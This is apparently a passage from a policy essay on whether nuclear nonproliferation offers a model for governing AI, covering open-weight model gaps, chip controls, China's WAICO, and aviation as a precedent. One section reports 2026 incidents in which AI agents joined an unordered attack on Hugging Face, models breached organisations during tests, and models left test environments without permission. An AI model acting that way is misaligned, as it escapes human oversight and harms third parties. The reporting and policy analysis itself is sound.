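A supplier that could inspect AI and withdraw it would still need other governments to want its offer. Nuclear suppliers had reactors, fuel and sometimes military protection that their customers could not easily get elsewhere, and by the 1970s both superpowers wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. A similar bargain over AI would depend on suppliers staying ahead and on governments keeping their promises, including those made on behalf of the private companies that build AI.

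### How far behind the free models are

In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests of AI models into one score, gave its highest rating, 58, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The three leading open-weight models on the same scale were all Chinese. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, against 45 for GLM-5.3 and 44 for Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026).

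These scores do not convert neatly into time, and one release can change the gap substantially, since the highest score was only 53 earlier that month. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the figure also roughly indicates how far open-weight models trail.

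A country that lost access to American models would therefore use a free one instead, so it would lose only the difference in value between the two. In the earlier example, an expelled country lost 10 a year for five years, or 50 in total, which was more than the 30 it could gain by breaking the terms. If a free model gives it 8 of the 10 each year, it loses only 2 a year, or 10 in total, and breaking the terms leaves it better off.

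The country is still behind after seven months, because the frontier keeps moving. That hardly matters for translating documents, but it might matter a great deal for computer security. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, recall that in April 2026 Anthropic reported that a pre-release version of Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. The company gave selected defenders access first. A government in that group could repair its systems before attackers had a free model of similar ability. A lead of several months can therefore support an offer of early access to defensive tools, but it is a poor basis for asking a country to give up frontier AI for good.

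Sharing may also shorten the lead. Dodge and Hochberg think the Chinese company DeepSeek "almost certainly" trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, on the outputs of Western models, although the suppliers forbid this. If they are right, remote access, the easiest form of sharing to withdraw, also helps rivals catch up.

### The longer lead in chips

A free model still needs chips to run on, and the lead in chips has lasted longer. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the American and allied hold on the supply chain has a half-life of five to ten years, which would leave between a quarter and a half of the present advantage after ten years. They expect a ten-year half-life only if governments enforce export controls much better than they do now. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven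 Chinese organisations trying to rent such chips through cloud services.

In their article, Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and Hochberg, a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies, argue for denial rather than sharing. They want Washington to withhold chips, cloud computing, software and talent from China and its allies as broadly as possible. They see Atoms for Peace as a discouraging precedent because some of the technology it shared and the people it trained ended up in weapons programmes. Their section on the current state of AI deserves some caution because they disclose that an AI model largely wrote it.

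Denying chips to China is compatible with offering them to other countries on conditions, and O'Keefe's Chips for Peace proposes both. But other countries will accept the conditions only if meeting them is less burdensome than turning to a Chinese supplier, which will become easier if Chinese chips improve.

### What China offers instead

In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and published a plan for international cooperation and technology sharing. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will be based (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The signatories include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) also lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and reports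 ten African and twelve Asian members.

The Shanghai government's notice, *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), promises "shared benefits" and safe, equitable development, but mentions no inspections or limits on what members may build. If WAICO works that way, a government could receive Chinese help without making the commitments that O'Keefe or Belfield would ask for. Dodge and Hochberg regard WAICO as a way for Beijing to set the rules, spread technology to its friends and slow the leader. Many signatories may simply want a second supplier, as reactor buyers did when the Soviet Union competed with the United States.

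Open-weight models also differ from Soviet nuclear aid in that China cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, whereas the Soviet Union kept some control over its partners by supplying their reactor fuel and taking it back. China may gain influence through chips, data centres and technical support, but free weights give it no more power to enforce conditions than they give the United States.

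Nuclear suppliers eventually dealt with competition by agreeing on common export rules. A similar agreement on AI would need China to restrict the release of its most capable open-weight models. China might want to do that if it came to fear what other countries or criminals could do with them. For now, releasing them wins Chinese companies users abroad and lowers the price American competitors can charge.

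### Private and dispersed, or a handful of firms

Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear-style control would fail even without Chinese competition, because AI development is private and dispersed. By their count, companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Only a few governments had nuclear weapons programmes, and intelligence agencies could watch for fuel, centrifuges and scientists crossing borders. No government has a similar monopoly on AI chips, talent or know-how, and rising investment gives companies a growing reason to look for loopholes. Klyman and Piliero accuse Nvidia of repeatedly circumventing American export controls.

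Part of their argument holds even if governments regulate the companies strictly. Retraining can strip out a model's protections, so a careful company can still give a government few assurances about what will happen if its model leaks.

But the number of notable models is a poor measure of how many organisations can build a frontier one. Ferguson counts around five leading American companies, and all of them depend on the same few chip suppliers. Klyman and Piliero concede that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, and that governments can limit who builds the most advanced models. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began with seven governments, so the number of companies at the frontier is not in itself an obstacle.

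Private ownership is not a decisive obstacle either. American companies have owned nuclear reactors under licence since 1954, and Anthropic disabled Fable and Mythos when the government restricted foreign access to them. The greater difficulty is that Washington has few standing rules that would let it promise another country that American companies will behave. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking some companies to let the government review powerful models 30 days before release. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

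Klyman and Piliero suggest a remedy from the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. Under a similar rule for AI, the US government would answer to other governments for an accident at OpenAI, so it would have a strong reason to regulate the company. The rule would help while only a few firms had models with a dangerous ability. Once anyone could download such models, it would often be hard to say which government was responsible.

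### Whether fear of AI is strong enough

Afina and Lewis, writing for the London think tank Chatham House in June 2023, argue that Hiroshima and Nagasaki made the danger of nuclear weapons known and measurable, and that deep fear of nuclear war led governments to create the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They found "no hard scientific evidence" that AI posed an existential or catastrophic risk. In their view, concern about such a risk drew attention away from harms AI was already doing, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. They accept that governments should study the larger risks, but warn that controlling AI too quickly could also do harm.

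The evidence has changed since then, most clearly on computer security. A model that finds thousands of flaws in widely used software shows that AI could do serious damage, though not that it could end civilisation. Governments can also agree to limit a technology without sharing the most extreme fears about it.

Fear also did not reliably lead to agreement. The Baruch Plan failed within two years of Hiroshima, when memories of the bombing were fresh. The IAEA did not open until 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not take effect until 1970. Between those dates, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the superpowers close to war. The following summer they set up a hotline and agreed to ban most nuclear tests, and around the same time Moscow began to support safeguards. A near miss may therefore have some of the same effect as a catastrophe in moving rivals to agree, at least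 if the leaders themselves have lived through it.

### Coercion and luck in the nuclear record

The *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026 argues more broadly against using the nuclear order as a model. The Russian translation, Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, attributes much nuclear restraint to superpower pressure and the high cost of weapons programmes. Besides South Korea, Taiwan and Sweden, it cites Libya, which abandoned its programme under long British and American pressure, and Switzerland, which found a bomb too expensive. China and France, two of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, did not join it until 1992.

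The use of coercion suggests that access alone was often too weak an incentive, which is a serious problem for the idea of repeating Atoms for Peace. Washington has much less leverage over countries such as Brazil and Indonesia than it had over South Korea, because they do not depend on American troops for their defence. Both have also signed up to China's organisation. Cost is less of a problem for the argument, since training a frontier model is also extremely expensive. But a country can avoid most of that cost by downloading a model, an option that did not exist for enrichment plants.

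The essay also argues that the world avoided nuclear war partly by luck. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American planners prepared an invasion without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were on the island. A Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear weapons.

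The world could have gone 81 years without nuclear war even if the system was quite dangerous all along. If the chance of war were 1% every year, the chance of avoiding it for 81 years would be 0.99⁸¹, or about 44%. At 2% a year, it would still be about 19%. But this argument applies mainly to deterrence between countries that already have the bomb. Luck is a weaker explanation for why only nine countries have it, since many governments separately decided not to build it, for reasons that included alliances and a lack of interest.

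### What the 2026 incidents changed

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave governments a real example of AI agents causing harm that nobody had ordered. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior...*, August 2026). At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

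The *Foreign Affairs* essay doubts that such events will sustain political pressure. It mentions disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that their models had left test environments and reached the internet without permission. The disclosures caused alarm in Washington, but the incidents are remote from most people's lives and have not done large-scale damage.

That judgement seems right about binding rules, but people inside the industry did react. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after further incidents, according to the Associated Press. The newsletter Regroup Playbook reports that nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI laboratories signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the most automated kinds of AI development. At the UN General Assembly that month, almost two-thirds of leaders mentioned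 AI in their speeches. It is hard to say how much of this attention came from the Hugging Face attack, because models were also improving quickly and several company heads were calling for a slower pace.

The incidents may also make some kinds of agreement easier to reach than others. An agent that escapes from a laboratory in California could attack a company in Shanghai, and the reverse is equally possible. The United States and China therefore both benefit from warning each other and comparing precautions. But a bargain over access also has to address deliberate misuse, and the incidents did little to bring governments closer to agreement on that.

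### Where governments stood in late 2026

An international agency for AI has influential supporters. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has suggested an equivalent of the IAEA for AI. A candidate to succeed him has called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) points to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments have managed before.

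Governments at the UN General Assembly disagreed about what to create. According to Regroup Playbook, Türkiye proposed a UN convention, Singapore a framework convention, and Britain a set of global principles. Germany and Singapore wanted mandatory testing and incident reporting. More than 30 countries supported a declaration led by Finland and Norway that called for human control over AI and for exploring whether a new institution was needed. The UN has already set up a scientific panel and a forum for discussion, but neither can carry out inspections.

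The United States and China made more definite progress. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical, but the American one calls the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the dialogue had begun and said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

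Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but the understanding did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, though VOA notes that Washington has licensed some sales, such as Nvidia's H200. The talks resemble the hotline of 1963 more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because they cover warnings and safety practice but do not trade chips for limits.

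| | What it covers | Limits on AI | Access in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and forum | Shared evidence and discussion | None | None |
| US-China dialogue | Incident warnings and testing methods | None | None |
| Trump-Xi understanding | Human involvement in military decisions | Spoken only | None |
| White House accord | Controls and auditors at six companies | Voluntary | None |
| China's WAICO | Cooperation and development | None announced | Shared benefits, with no terms announced |

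Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, considers an AI version of the IAEA unlikely, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). He thinks verification is practically impossible, citing the secrecy of advanced projects and the huge number of users. His remarks are a scholar's opinion rather than official policy. Russia has joined WAICO, but this does not contradict him because WAICO's announced terms involve no inspections.

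### Whether the parties would keep their promises

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign an AI agreement and then cheat, because American courts would hold the United States to its terms while the Chinese Communist Party would ignore them at home. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and with Soviet behaviour in the Cold War. That difference between the two countries is real, but their examples are selective. Under the 1987 missile treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under each other's inspection, although Washington later accused Russia of breaking the treaty. Verification made those reductions possible, and no comparable method exists for AI.

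Even two honest governments might find it hard to trust each other for long. Kluth points out that players who repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma many times can settle into cooperation, as the superpowers did through deterrence. Suppose, with invented figures, that each side gains 3 in every round if both hold back and 1 if both race, and that a side that races alone gains 5. Once either side cheats, both race in every later round. If *w* is the chance of another round, holding back is worth 3/(1 − *w*), while cheating is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Holding back is at least as good as cheating only if *w* is 0.5 or more.

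A government therefore has a reason to keep a bargain if it expects a long rivalry, but not if it expects a decisive victory soon. Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI wins". If he and Xi both believe this, any promise to slow down becomes weaker as the end of the race appears closer.

After the reversal on the diffusion framework and the sudden cutoff of Fable, smaller countries might doubt the United States as much as they doubt China. A president would find it harder to abandon an agreement that Congress had approved, but Congress has not approved any of the arrangements made in 2026.

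### Civil aviation as a precedent

Regroup Playbook proposes civil aviation as a better guide than nuclear technology. In late 1944 more than 50 countries met in Chicago to agree on rules for international flights. The United States, which had a large lead in building aircraft, wanted open skies. Britain feared an American monopoly and wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. They never settled the dispute, and countries negotiated landing rights in separate deals. But technical committees agreed on common standards for weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has maintained these standards since 1947, and national regulators enforce them.

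An AI agency on this pattern would set standards for testing and incident reporting, and leave chips and export controls to smaller groups of countries. The United States and China could take part without first resolving their rivalry. In aviation, pilots and companies can also report mistakes without fear that the report will be used against them in court, although regulators still punish gross negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. AI laboratories might disclose more near misses under similar protection.

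The aviation system also makes access conditional. The American regulator assesses how well other governments supervise their airlines, and it does not let airlines from countries that fall short open new routes to the United States. This leverage does not weaken as a technological lead does, because an airport cannot be copied. Countries with large markets could similarly refuse AI services that had not passed agreed tests, even if they had no frontier developer of their own. However, a border or airport check would not stop people from downloading a model.

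Aviation is also a weaker precedent for the gravest dangers. The Chicago Convention covers civil aircraft but not military ones, so a close copy would not cover military AI. The Soviet Union did not join ICAO until 1970, which suggests that technical standards do not always bring in a rival quickly. Regulators learned to make flying safe by investigating many crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people in one place, but an AI failure could spread across borders before investigators had a first case to learn from. An unsafe airline endangers its own passengers and planes, whereas most of the harm from a dangerous model may fall on people who have no dealings with its developer.
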